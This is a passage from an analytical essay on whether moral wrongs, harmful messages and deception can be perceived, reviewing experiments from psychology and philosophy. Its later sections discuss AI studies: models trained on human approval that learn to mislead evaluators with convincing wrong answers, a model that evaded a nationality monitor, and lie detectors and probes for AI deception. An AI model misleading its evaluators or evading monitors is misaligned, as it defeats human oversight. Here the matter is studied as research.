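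The researchers compared each set of photographs with itself, so the early response can't simply be due to the immoral ones being, say, darker. But a photograph with blood in it may still stand out among twenty without any. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that injury, conflict and blood could explain part of the effect, as could a general sensitivity to threat. They recommend including pictures that are just as upsetting but morally neutral. A picture of a flood victim might work. Without such pictures, we can't tell whether the students' brains were responding to wrongdoing, to harm or to a surface cue.

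This also may not have been a response to unattended pictures at a glance. The students noticed 91% of the changes to the cross, so they were watching it, but the photographs surrounded it and may have been hard to ignore. Each photograph also appeared about a hundred times during the experiment. The researchers chose the two electrodes and the time windows to analyse partly by looking at the averaged responses, which makes it easier to mistake a chance difference for a real one. The study also had only 20 students, so the result needs repeating.

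Shirai and Ogawa (2022), in *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification*, used a different method, crowding, to make pictures hard to see. Crowding is the difficulty of identifying something at the edge of your vision when similar things surround it. Sixteen students first learnt to associate four faces with short descriptions of behaviour. The descriptions for two faces included immoral acts, such as hiding company money abroad so that employees were paid less, while those for the other two included only neutral acts, such as shopping for T-shirts. The students then saw one of the faces for 200 ms to the left or right of where they were looking, sometimes surrounded by six other faces, and had to say whether it belonged to "a bad person".

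When other faces surrounded the target, the students were right more often about the bad people than about the others. They were no better at telling the bad people's gender than the others'. Shirai and Ogawa conclude that people can extract moral information from a face they can't clearly see. The students did tend to answer "bad person" when unsure, but they could also tell the two kinds of face apart well above chance, so Shirai and Ogawa think this tendency doesn't fully explain the result.

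This reply seems too weak, because telling the faces apart better than chance doesn't show that the immoral ones were easier to detect. A student who recognises half the crowded faces, and says "bad person" whenever she fails to recognise one, would also beat chance. She would be right about every bad person and only half of the others, even though she found bad people no easier to recognise.

In a second experiment, 12 students had to pick which of two faces they had just seen in a crowd, and they did worse with faces they had learnt to associate with wrongdoing than with neutral ones. So the association may affect how people process a face. But the pictures didn't show any wrongdoing. The faces all had neutral expressions, and different students learnt to associate different faces with wrongdoing. At most, the students quickly remembered what they had read about someone, as a labeller might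 with a politician she dislikes.

### What networks learn from moral ratings

Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025), in *MoralNet*, tested how well a picture's moral rating can be predicted from the picture alone. They adapted AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to sort photographs into ten categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. The correct category was the one most human raters had chosen. On 589 photographs not used in training, the network was right 27.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time if the categories were equally common.

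The researchers also trained simpler programs for comparison. One that used only the objects AlexNet detected in each photograph was right 23.6% of the time, almost as often as the full network. Programs that used only a photograph's colours, or only how coarse or fine its patterns were, were of very little use. So raters were probably not responding mainly to how dark or red a photograph was. But they could still have been responding to surface cues such as the presence of a gun, which you can recognise without judging whether anyone is doing harm with it.

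Lauer and colleagues also had 30 people judge 120 of the photographs while in a brain scanner. A program could use activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain to tell any two of the ten categories apart better than chance. This does not establish that moral judgement happens in vision, because the scanner tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds, long enough for people's thoughts about a photograph to affect activity in those areas. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

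Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, made finer predictions for the same photographs. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, from which they predicted people's average ratings on six moral scales. The predictions accounted for about 63% of the variation in the ratings. This fell to 59% with greyscale versions of the photographs, so colour added little. Predictions from machine-written captions instead of photographs accounted for at most 43%.

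Zhu and colleagues conclude that captions alone can't capture how people respond morally to images. That is true of the captions they used, but longer descriptions might have done better. A caption that mentions a soldier and a child, for example, could leave out that he is hugging her. The better predictions, made with CLIP, drew on background knowledge as well as the image. CLIP learnt to represent pictures by matching them with text, so its representations already reflect much of what people write about soldiers and explosions.

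Both teams also trained their programs to predict ratings, so the programs would repeat any mistake that most raters made.

### A fast answer can still be an inference

People who condemn an act within a few hundred milliseconds of seeing it could still have inferred that it was wrong. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road may likewise brake at once because she infers that a child might follow it, even though she hasn't seen one.

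A glance may also miss what matters most to people when they judge wrongness, which is what the agent was thinking (Kupfer et al., 2026, *Mental states*). In Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments, people judged an action wrong chiefly to the extent that the agent wanted to cause harm and believed that she would, whether or not any harm occurred. A glance at a photograph may reveal the agent and the injury, but her beliefs and desires are much harder to see. People may then infer them from the outcome, which Kupfer et al. point out can influence what we think the agent had in mind. Someone who sees a woman standing over a man on the ground may be too quick to assume that she meant to knock him down.

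Suppose the photograph shows a woman pushing a man hard in the chest. A viewer who sees it for 90 ms can tell who is pushing whom and correctly judge that the push is rough. The viewer could look for another hour without learning whether the two are actors who rehearsed the push, whether the man had just grabbed the woman by the hair, or whether she was pushing him away from a van reversing towards him outside the frame.

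## Can harm in written words be perceived?

Suppose a woman gets the message "I know where your daughter goes to school." It is reassuring if it comes from a neighbour who has offered to drive the girl home, but a threat if it comes from a stranger who has just lost an argument with her online. The words and their meaning are the same in both cases. The stranger's message is cruel because of who sent it and why, which she knows from the argument rather than from the words.

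The onlooker in Harman's example can see the cat burning, but a reader has only the text in front of her. Even if she can perceive what a sentence means, a perceptualist still has to show how she could perceive what someone is doing by sending it.

### Seeing what a word means

A page of Russian looks different to someone once she has learnt the language. Scotto (2019) notes in *Meaning is a physiognomy* that Siegel uses this example to argue that experts see more than colours and shapes. The argument has the same form as the pine-tree argument, but with words instead of trees. Berit Brogaard similarly thinks that fluent listeners perceive the meaning of what people say to them.

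Casey O'Callaghan denies that we hear meanings. If we did, the "bank" of a river should sound different from the "bank" that lends money, but the two sound the same. They also look the same on the page. O'Callaghan thinks that learning a language teaches us to hear its sounds better, and a reader of Russian may similarly have learnt to see letters and whole words where she used to see strokes. Some of the reading effects that Scotto describes fit this explanation. Fluent readers can read a word when some of its letters are missing or in the wrong order, and they find familiar words easier to copy than unfamiliar ones. These skills could change how a page looks even if readers don't see meanings.

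Scotto is more interested in Wittgenstein's view that we see a familiar word much as we see a face. If you repeat a word often enough, it loses its meaning and becomes a mere sound. An ambiguous word can switch from one meaning to another, as the duck-rabbit does, while its letters stay the same. Here too, Wittgenstein is inclined to say that we see something different rather than just interpret it differently. But he thinks we don't have these experiences when we read automatically. A labeller who has already read hundreds of comments may understand every word of the next one without having such an experience, so understanding a comment can't depend on it.

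Even if we see what words mean, the woman with the daughter needs more than their meaning to recognise the threat, because the neighbour's words mean the same as the stranger's. Brogaard thinks context can affect how we perceive an utterance, without any need for inference. Luca Gasparri and Michael Murez reply that using context to work out what someone means usually takes inference. Their view seems more plausible for this message. The woman could easily say what makes it a threat, and she would stop believing it was one as soon as she learnt that her neighbour had a new phone number. But she would also give up a perceptual belief if she learnt of evidence against it, so this doesn't settle the matter.

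### Cruelty in books

Hutton imagines someone who reads a book about the brutalities of slavery, is deeply moved, and comes to believe that slavery is wrong. Her belief seems justified, though she has seen only print. Wodak makes the same point about imagined cases. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both critics want a single source of justification, much as Väyrynen wants a single explanation of our moral impressions. Hutton proposes emotion, and Wodak proposes intuition.

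Perceptualists can again reply that their view covers only some cases, and that books and thought experiments justify moral beliefs in another way. According to the encyclopedia, this reply needs care, because if the other way can justify the reader's belief about slavery, it may also justify the onlooker's belief about the cat, and then perception isn't needed to explain why the onlooker's belief is justified.

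McGrath's work suggests a way to avoid this problem. Suppose you saw a father hug his child yesterday and saw that it was good. If someone describes a nearly identical hug today, you can judge it from memory. Apparent armchair reflection may therefore depend on earlier perception. This explanation works well for hugs, but few readers of a book about slavery have witnessed anything like what it describes. They would have to build their judgement from smaller cruelties they have seen, and it is hard to describe how they do this without mentioning inference.

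A threatening message also gives the perceptualist a better case than a book about slavery does, because the stranger threatens the woman by sending it. She has the cruel act itself in front of her, whereas the book's reader learns about cruelty that happened somewhere else. She is more like someone watching the cat burn than someone reading about it. A labeller who sees the message a week later is somewhere in between, since she has the stranger's exact words but isn't the person he was trying to frighten.

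### Do moral words stand out?

Psychologists have looked for an effect of morality at a much earlier stage of reading, when people are still recognising single words. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, showed people strings of letters for about 40 to 60 ms and asked whether each one was a word. Some of the words related to morality, such as "illegal", and others didn't, such as "limited". The two sets were matched for word length and for how common the words are in English. People correctly identified the moral words more often, but only when the words appeared so briefly that they were at the edge of awareness.

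Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, suspected that people's better recognition of moral words had little to do with morality or vision. The moral words, which included "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", were related to one another, while the other words, which included "steel", "tired" and "house", were not. People recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", because one word brings related words to mind. "Crime" might help people recognise "jail" in the same way, without making "jail" any easier to see.

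If so, any set of related words should have the same advantage. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with clothing words, such as "robe" and "slippers", instead of moral words. People also identified these more often than unrelated words. Another experiment produced the same result with transport words, such as "passenger".

Gantman and Van Bavel have replied that two similar results can have different causes. Firestone and Scholl hadn't randomly assigned people to the moral, clothing and transport experiments, and they compared the results only by setting them side by side. They also published figures showing that clothing and transport words helped people recognise later words of the same kind, but no such figures for the moral words. Gantman and Van Bavel doubt that moral words are as closely connected as "pilot" and "airport", since "kill" and "just" have little in common except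 that both concern morality. They accept that memory plays some part, but think people also become aware more easily of whatever matters to them. They would expect hungry people, for example, to become aware of food words more easily.

The reply is fair, but it leaves their own explanation with less support. Slippers don't matter much to most people, so something other than importance must explain why clothing words stood out, and the same thing could explain the moral words. Gantman and her colleagues have since found the moral advantage again in a modified version of the task. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but Firestone and Scholl would also expect the advantage, so finding it again doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would give each person a single moral word among hundreds of unrelated ones, so that no other moral word could bring it to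 mind. The experiment would need a great many people, since each would see only one moral word.

Even if moral words stand out, this would be poor evidence that people perceive harm in what they read, because a word like "kill" is a surface cue. It occurs in the harmless "this should kill the pain" but not in the threat "I know where your daughter goes to school". A labeller who notices such words immediately might get faster at spotting them without getting better at spotting threats.

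### Brain responses to immoral statements

Researchers can learn about harm only by varying what a whole statement means. In 2009, Jos Van Berkum and colleagues had people with Christian values read statements such as "I think euthanasia is", which ended in either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The words appeared one at a time while electrodes recorded electrical activity at the scalp. According to *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* (Yang, Luo and Zhang, 2017), a word that clashed with the reader's values produced a different response between 200 and 250 ms after it appeared. The word "acceptable" is not objectionable in itself, so the readers must have connected it with euthanasia, and with their view of euthanasia, within about a quarter of a second.

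In their own experiment, Yang and colleagues asked whether this early response depends on the reader. They showed 27 people a rapid stream of words, each for 250 ms, which included words for immoral, disgusting and neutral behaviour. They measured a response that usually peaks between 200 and 300 ms after someone sees something meaningful. They also used a questionnaire to find out how much each person cared about the suffering of others. Among the 14 who cared most, immoral words produced a larger response than neutral ones and disgusting words didn't. Among the 12 who cared least, it was the other way round. (The researchers left out one person with extreme results.)

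Participants rated the immoral and disgusting words as about equally unpleasant, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the pattern. But the evidence is weak. Yang and colleagues first looked for a correlation between people's scores and their brain responses, and it was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of correlations they tested. They divided the small sample into two groups only after that. If the result holds up, two labellers could differ in how they respond to a word before either has had time to think about it.

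Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, wanted to know whether a chatbot could one day learn what its users think of its answers from their brain activity. They chose 13 students with egalitarian views and showed them short news clips on topics such as the treatment of women in Iran. After each clip, the students read ten statements that the researchers had written but passed off as YouTube comments. The last word of each comment revealed which side the commenter was on. For example, one comment said that women who don't cover their heads should be "imprisoned", and another said that women in Iran deserve more "independence".

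A program trained on each student's brain activity could tell these final words from neutral words about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The neutral words, such as "should" and "idea", came from the middle of the comments. The moral words always came last, after a short pause, and stayed on the screen longer, so the program may have been detecting the end of a sentence.

This problem disappeared when the program had to tell comments the students agreed with from comments they found objectionable, because both kinds of word came last, but the program was then right only 52% of the time. With the same students, it could tell true statements from false ones, such as that a baby cat is a puppy, 62% of the time, so the equipment wasn't simply too crude. Gherman and Zander add that other researchers had also failed to do this with single responses from Van Berkum's experiment.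 A difference that appears when researchers average many responses may be too faint to show how one person reacted to one comment.

The best-designed of these experiments, in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested the same word in the same sentence and varied only the sentence before it. In one example, a driver "sped up". Some readers had just learnt that children were crossing the road, others that the car had no gas, and others something that made speeding up ordinary. The 33 readers only had to understand the sentences, not judge them.

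In a study by Meng and colleagues, readers' brain activity began to differ at about 300 ms when a driver's action was immoral, and later when it was impossible. The size of the response also depended on how immoral the action was, even after allowing for how plausible it was. Surprise doesn't seem to explain this, because the impossible actions were harder to predict than the immoral ones, based on a language model's estimates for each word.

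However, the researchers had chosen the immoral versions that people found most emotionally moving, so readers may have been responding to the danger rather than to the wrong. A version in which the brakes fail would put the children in the same danger without anyone doing wrong. Earlier experiments of this kind also found different brain responses to immoral statements, at different times, so later experiments may not confirm the 300 ms figure.

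Even so, readers connect the children to "sped up" remarkably quickly. An inferentialist would say that readers already had one premise and needed only the second. Brogaard could say that the first sentence changed how they perceived the second. Both would expect the response to disappear if nobody had mentioned the children.

### A comment without its conversation

A labeller who sees a comment without the surrounding conversation may lack the context needed to judge whether it is harmful. *Interpretation modeling* (Allein, Truşcǎ and Moens, 2023) shows how differently people fill in missing context. The study used sentences from a Reddit forum where people post controversial opinions and invite others to change their minds. Crowdworkers picked out 2,018 sentences that seemed to imply something about someone's character. About five other crowdworkers then read each sentence, along with the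 title of the post, and explained in their own words what they thought it meant.

In one sentence, the writer complained that the ANC, a South African political party, had used its large majority to pursue Marxist policies instead of building the country. One reader thought the writer supported apartheid. Another thought it meant that the country had given importance to socio-economic policies. Only 291 of the 2,018 sentences, or 14%, led all the readers to agree that the writer was judging someone.

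This figure overstates the disagreement. If each reader had a 68% chance of finding a judgement in a sentence, five independent readers would all find one only about 14% of the time. But readers who did find a judgement often disagreed about whether it was favourable. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the readers saw the rest of the post, so we can't tell how much a longer extract would have reduced the disagreement. It would probably have reduced it somewhat, because readers seem to have relied on the title. Their interpretations followed from the title and sentence together more often than from the sentence alone.

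Allein and colleagues also ran the sentences and the interpretations through an automatic tool that scores how toxic a text is, or roughly how rude or abusive. It found toxicity in some interpretations but not in the sentences they were based on. Allein and colleagues think interpretations could therefore help moderators find hidden abuse. They might, but a reader can also see abuse that the writer never intended, and the tool would give that interpretation a high score too.

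To measure how a conversation affects judgments of toxicity, researchers can give one group of labellers the comments alone and another group the same comments with the messages that came before, then count how many comments the two groups label differently. A third group should also label the comments alone, because people disagree even when they have read the same thing. If adding the conversation changes the labels of 60 in 1,000 comments, but the two groups without it differ on 50, most of the 60 changes may be due to ordinary disagreement between labellers.

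The total can mislead in other ways. If context changes 35 comments from harmless to toxic and 25 from toxic to harmless, the number of toxic comments rises by only 10, so context seems hardly to matter even though it changed 60 judgments. And if most of the comments are like "thanks for the link", few could be judged differently whatever came before them. The same effect of context would look much larger in a sample of reported comments. So context could matter a great deal for comments that are hard to judge, even if it changes only a small percentage of the whole sample.

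Sarcasm is the most familiar example. The comment "So brave of you to post this" is praise under a nurse's account of reporting her hospital for unsafe staffing. Under a photograph of a large woman in a swimsuit, it is probably mockery, though there is no tone of voice to confirm it. But if the woman wrote the day before that she was afraid to show her surgical scar, the comment looks kind again. The labeller might change her mind twice as she reads further back, and each new reading might strike her immediately.

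Writers sometimes quote harmful words that someone else said. A tenant tells a support group that her landlord insulted her, and another member asks what he said. She answers, "People like you should be put down." A labeller who sees only this answer will take the tenant for the abuser, and removing it would silence the victim. Quotation marks would help, but many people leave them out, and a harasser could use them while posting the same line under her photographs every day. Even when writers make clear that they are reporting other people's views, readers may guess at the writers' own. In one of the Reddit sentences, the writer reported that many people in the comments believed women were pickier than men about appearance. A reader concluded that the writer disagreed, although the sentence does not indicate the writer's view.

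Even the whole conversation may not be enough to tell whether a reclaimed slur is abusive. Suppose a woman posts a video of herself mending a motorbike, and someone comments, "Never doubt a dyke with a spanner." The comment is affectionate if it comes from her girlfriend, but harassment if it comes from a man who has been following her from one site to another. The labeller needs to know who wrote it, and the thread may show only a username. The labeller could mistake the way people talk among themselves for abuse, as might happen with an unfamiliar dialect.

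In a remark that Scotto discusses, Wittgenstein writes that a word may have a different character in different contexts, but that "there is one character – a face – that it always has". Someone who has had "dyke" shouted at her in the street may still see that face in the girlfriend's comment, even when she knows who wrote it and finds the joke funny. A labeller who sees it too has noticed something real about the word, but she still has to find out how the girlfriend was using it.

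## Can deception be recognised from how a message looks or sounds?

A landlord tells his tenant, "An engineer serviced the boiler last month." If he knows that nobody came, he is lying. If he paid an engineer who filled in the form without doing the work, he is making an honest mistake. If he says it while they both stand in water from the burst boiler, he is joking. The sentence is false in all three cases. An engineer who inspected the boiler could prove that without learning whether the landlord had lied, and the lie and the mistake might sound exactly the same.

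They differ in what the landlord believes and what he is trying to do. Deceiving someone here means trying to give them a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Lying is one way of doing this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar on the traditional definition makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it.

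A lie in this sense can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, so he lies and says the man is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him.

People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Our landlord would be paltering if he said "An engineer came last month" about a man who came to mend the doorbell.

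Philosophers disagree about exactly what these definitions should cover. *Lying and Deception* notes that some argue a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. It is also unsettled whether keeping someone from learning the truth counts as deceiving them. A labeller would have to decide that before labelling a chatbot that recommends a drug and leaves out its side effects. She would also need to know things the message may not reveal, such as what the sender believes and intends. Without other evidence, she can recognise deception only if deceptive messages look or sound different from honest ones.

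### Slightly better than a coin

In a typical lie-detection experiment, college students are recorded making true statements and deliberately false ones, for example about their opinions or an event they witnessed. Other people then watch the recordings and say who was lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges without special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

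The judges therefore tended to believe people. This is sensible when most people are honest, but their accusations are still unreliable. Suppose a labeller with the same success rates reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are deceptive. She will flag 47 of the deceptive messages and 351 of the 900 honest ones, so about seven in eight of her "deceptive" labels will be wrong.

Bond and DePaulo later looked for people who were unusually good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the highest scores were about 75%, no better than the luckiest of so many people could have done by guessing. For example, if 1,000 people each tossed a coin to judge 16 statements, about 38 of them would get at least 12 right. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

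Accuracy doesn't vary much from one setting to another, according to the same body of research. This weakens the objection that students in an experiment have little to lose and so give less away than a suspect facing prison would. A better objection is that people outside the laboratory often catch lies in other ways. The tenant, for example, can ring the engineer. The 54% figure measures how well people judge from the statement and the person making it, so it is little guide to how well they would do if they could check.

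### Poor judges or poor cues?

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, used four meta-analyses to test whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong cues or because liars provide few good ones. They concluded that the main problem was the lack of good cues. Levine (2018) reports that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, which suggests that people also look for the wrong cues.

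One of these analyses compared 66 cues with people's judgements in 153 samples. People were much more likely to think someone was lying if the person seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). Eye contact made little difference to their judgements, regardless of what they said about it. The cues that made people suspicious were broadly the same ones that accompanied real lies, but their connection with lying was weak. An earlier review led by DePaulo examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no connection with lying.

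To separate the judge's skill from the quality of the cues, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. In this model, a judge can't observe deception itself and has to view it through cues, as if through a lens. Researchers score each statement for cues such as hesitation and detail. They find the weighted sum of these scores that best predicts whether the statement is a lie, and another that best predicts what the judge will say about it. Her accuracy then breaks down as follows:

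accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best prediction of it from the cues. It measures how much the cues give away. (The "e" stands for environment.)
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the best prediction of them from the cues. It is high if she responds to the same cues in the same way each time. (The "s" stands for subject, meaning the judge.)
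- G is the correlation between those two predictions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the part of the truth that the cues fail to predict and the part of her verdicts that they fail to predict. The square roots measure how large those parts are.

A judge might weight the cues almost perfectly (G = 0.95), apply them consistently (Rs = 0.9) and pick up nothing else (C = 0). If the cues predict lies weakly (Re = 0.3), her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26. When half the statements are lies and she judges half the statements to be lies, she will be right about 63% of the time. With cues that predict lies well (Re = 0.9), her accuracy rises to about 0.77 and she is right about 88% of the time, although she is no more skilled. Training would hardly help her with the weak cues, because even using them perfectly would only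 raise her accuracy to 0.3. This is why Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs valid cues as well as practice.

The second half of the equation bears on whether people perceive deception. If the judge could hear that a statement was deceitful without relying on any of the cues the researchers had scored, her verdicts would follow the truth more closely than those cues allow, and C would be positive. If C were 0.3, her accuracy with the weak cues would rise from 0.26 to 0.38. A positive C wouldn't prove that she perceived the deceit, since she might have noticed a cue that nobody had scored. But people are right only 54% of the time, so such an ability could explain very little of their success.

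### Ignoring everything but detail

Weak cues can still be of some use. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people detect lies better when they use only the best cue. Across nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, videotaped interviews and live interviews, people who could use any cue did no better than chance, while those who judged only how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. They looked for details such as people, places and times instead of nervousness or a lack of eye contact (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

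People who judged detail alone still made many mistakes. Zickfeld and Elbæk, in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, report figures for two of the studies. In one, people who judged detail alone were right 58.9% of the time, and people who considered four cues, including detail, were right 54.3% of the time. The evidence for a difference was weak, as the data were only about two and a half times as likely if there was one as if there wasn't. In the other study, people who judged detail alone also had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict. They were right 66.4% of the time, against 59.1% for people who used several cues. This evidence was stronger, by a factor of nearly eight, but people using the rule still got about a third of their verdicts wrong.

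These results are compatible with Hartwig and Bond's. Weak cues limit how accurately anyone can detect deception, and people who try to combine many cues may not reach even that limit, perhaps because they combine them differently each time. The results also count against the idea that we can hear deceit in a person's voice. If we could, telling people to ignore everything except detail should have made them less accurate. Instead, they improved when they stopped trying to sense deception and rated detail, a surface cue.

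A surface cue is also easy to fake. Once the landlord knows the rule, he can say that Colin from Hartley's serviced the boiler at twenty to ten on the fourteenth. A language model can add such details to anything it writes.

How well the cues reveal deception also seems to depend on the material. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI lie detection was slightly better than chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% accurate for statements from real trials. Perhaps people lie less skilfully when more is at stake, but the trial statements might also contain clues unrelated to how liars speak, such as whether the speaker is the defendant.

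Even a good detector may not help people as much as it could. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements after seeing an AI system's verdicts. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so guessing scores 0.5. People advised by a highly accurate system, which scored 0.90 on its own, scored only 0.76. People advised by a poor system, which scored 0.54, scored 0.57. The good advice helped, but people would have done better by following all of it.

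### Wrong answers that look right

Checking an AI system's answer resembles detecting a lie in one way, since the person checking often has to rely on how good the answer looks. Developers who train a model on human approval could therefore teach it to produce good-looking answers instead of correct ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training with a reward model described earlier.)

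In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using one reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. They trained the programming model by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests, to simulate a hurried evaluator.

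After training, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more correct. They also made more mistakes about it:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All outputs misjudged, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
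| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were still making an effort, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

The lens model helps explain what went wrong, because training removed many of the cues that had given mistakes away. Before training, a wrong answer often came with irrelevant evidence, or with an argument that started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. Evaluators were right to be suspicious of both. After training, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

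It is less clear whether ordinary training would do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model that wrote the arguments received so little of the passage during training that it couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design.

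Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned step by step, and the full passage. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learnt very little, though it no longer became less accurate as its reward increased. So the missing text explains much of the original result, but apparently not all of it. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. We still have good evidence that people can find a trained model's wrong answers more convincing, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

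### Which of these two is lying?

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, asked people to look for a liar, whereas Wen's evaluators were looking for mistakes. In their game, the player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. The player knows that one agent is allowed to deceive her and that the other has been told to tell the truth. She can ask each up to four questions before deciding which one to shut down.

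During a three-day trial in Italian, people completed 415 games and picked the right agent in 56.6% of them. This is close to the rate Bond and DePaulo found for human liars, but the explanation seems to be different, because here the players failed to use fairly good cues. The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, and a simple rule based on such signs was right 75.6% of the time. Perhaps the players were too busy comparing alibis to notice that one agent was saying less.

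Teaching people the rule would be risky. The signs may be specific to this model and its instructions, and they might disappear if the model were also told to answer as fully as an honest agent would. Unlike most users, the players also knew that one of the agents might lie and had an honest one to compare it with.

### What a label of "deceptive" claims about a model

The game's designers know which agent could lie because they decided it, but an auditor reading an ordinary conversation has no such information. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't yet have the examples needed to test a lie detector for AI systems, because we can't confidently say which examples are deceptive. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Calling an answer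 deceptive in this sense is a claim about what the model believes and wants.

A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because it has learnt that whining gets it into the garden. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may have no idea what she believes. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. To find out whether the dog is more like the insect or the poker player, we could see whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical.

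The same problem arises with models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learnt to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether it was hiding its reasons or had just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

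A model may also be playing a role. One honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent whose underground facility has had a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. The test would count this reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anybody, since it seemed to be writing fiction. The same doubt applies to the deceptive agent in *RogueAI*, because it is a character in a detective game.

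Alternatively, Smith and colleagues think Gemini's beliefs about itself may have changed. When they told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning. If it had been playing a role, inviting it to stop should have ended the act, as it usually did with the secret service agent. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, it wasn't lying, just as the landlord whose engineer had cheated him wasn't lying.

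We can often infer what people and animals believe from what they do, because we have a good idea of what they want. A dog that trots to the kitchen at noon probably wants food and believes there is some there. We know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants, so many combinations of beliefs and goals could explain the same answer. And if the model only talks, we can't detect deception by comparing its words with its other actions.

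### What auditors go by

The most direct evidence of deception is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to a passage quoted in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, OpenAI built a simple monitor to search the reasoning of its o1 models for cases where they knowingly gave users false information or left out something crucial. Labellers for *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of coding models, similarly classed a model as actively deceptive if it recognised that a task was impossible or had conflicting requirements and then gave a misleading final answer.

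If a model writes that no solution exists and then tells the user that the program works, the contradiction is much better evidence of deception than a confident tone, and it is hard to call it a mistake. But *SWE-DeceptionBench* also uses the label "passive deception" for answers that help with a deceptive aim, even if they include warnings. A model that helps a user deceive someone else hasn't necessarily deceived anyone itself, so this label covers something quite different from a model deceiving its user. An automatic judge agreed with the final human labels 94% of the time, so it could apply these definitions much as people did, but this agreement doesn't show that the definitions pick out a single kind of behaviour.

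Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, so an auditor who relies on it will miss any deception it doesn't reveal. Some researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate deceptive answers from honest ones. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested such probes in *Caught in the Act*. The best were right more than 90% of the time, but those for the smallest models did no better than chance.

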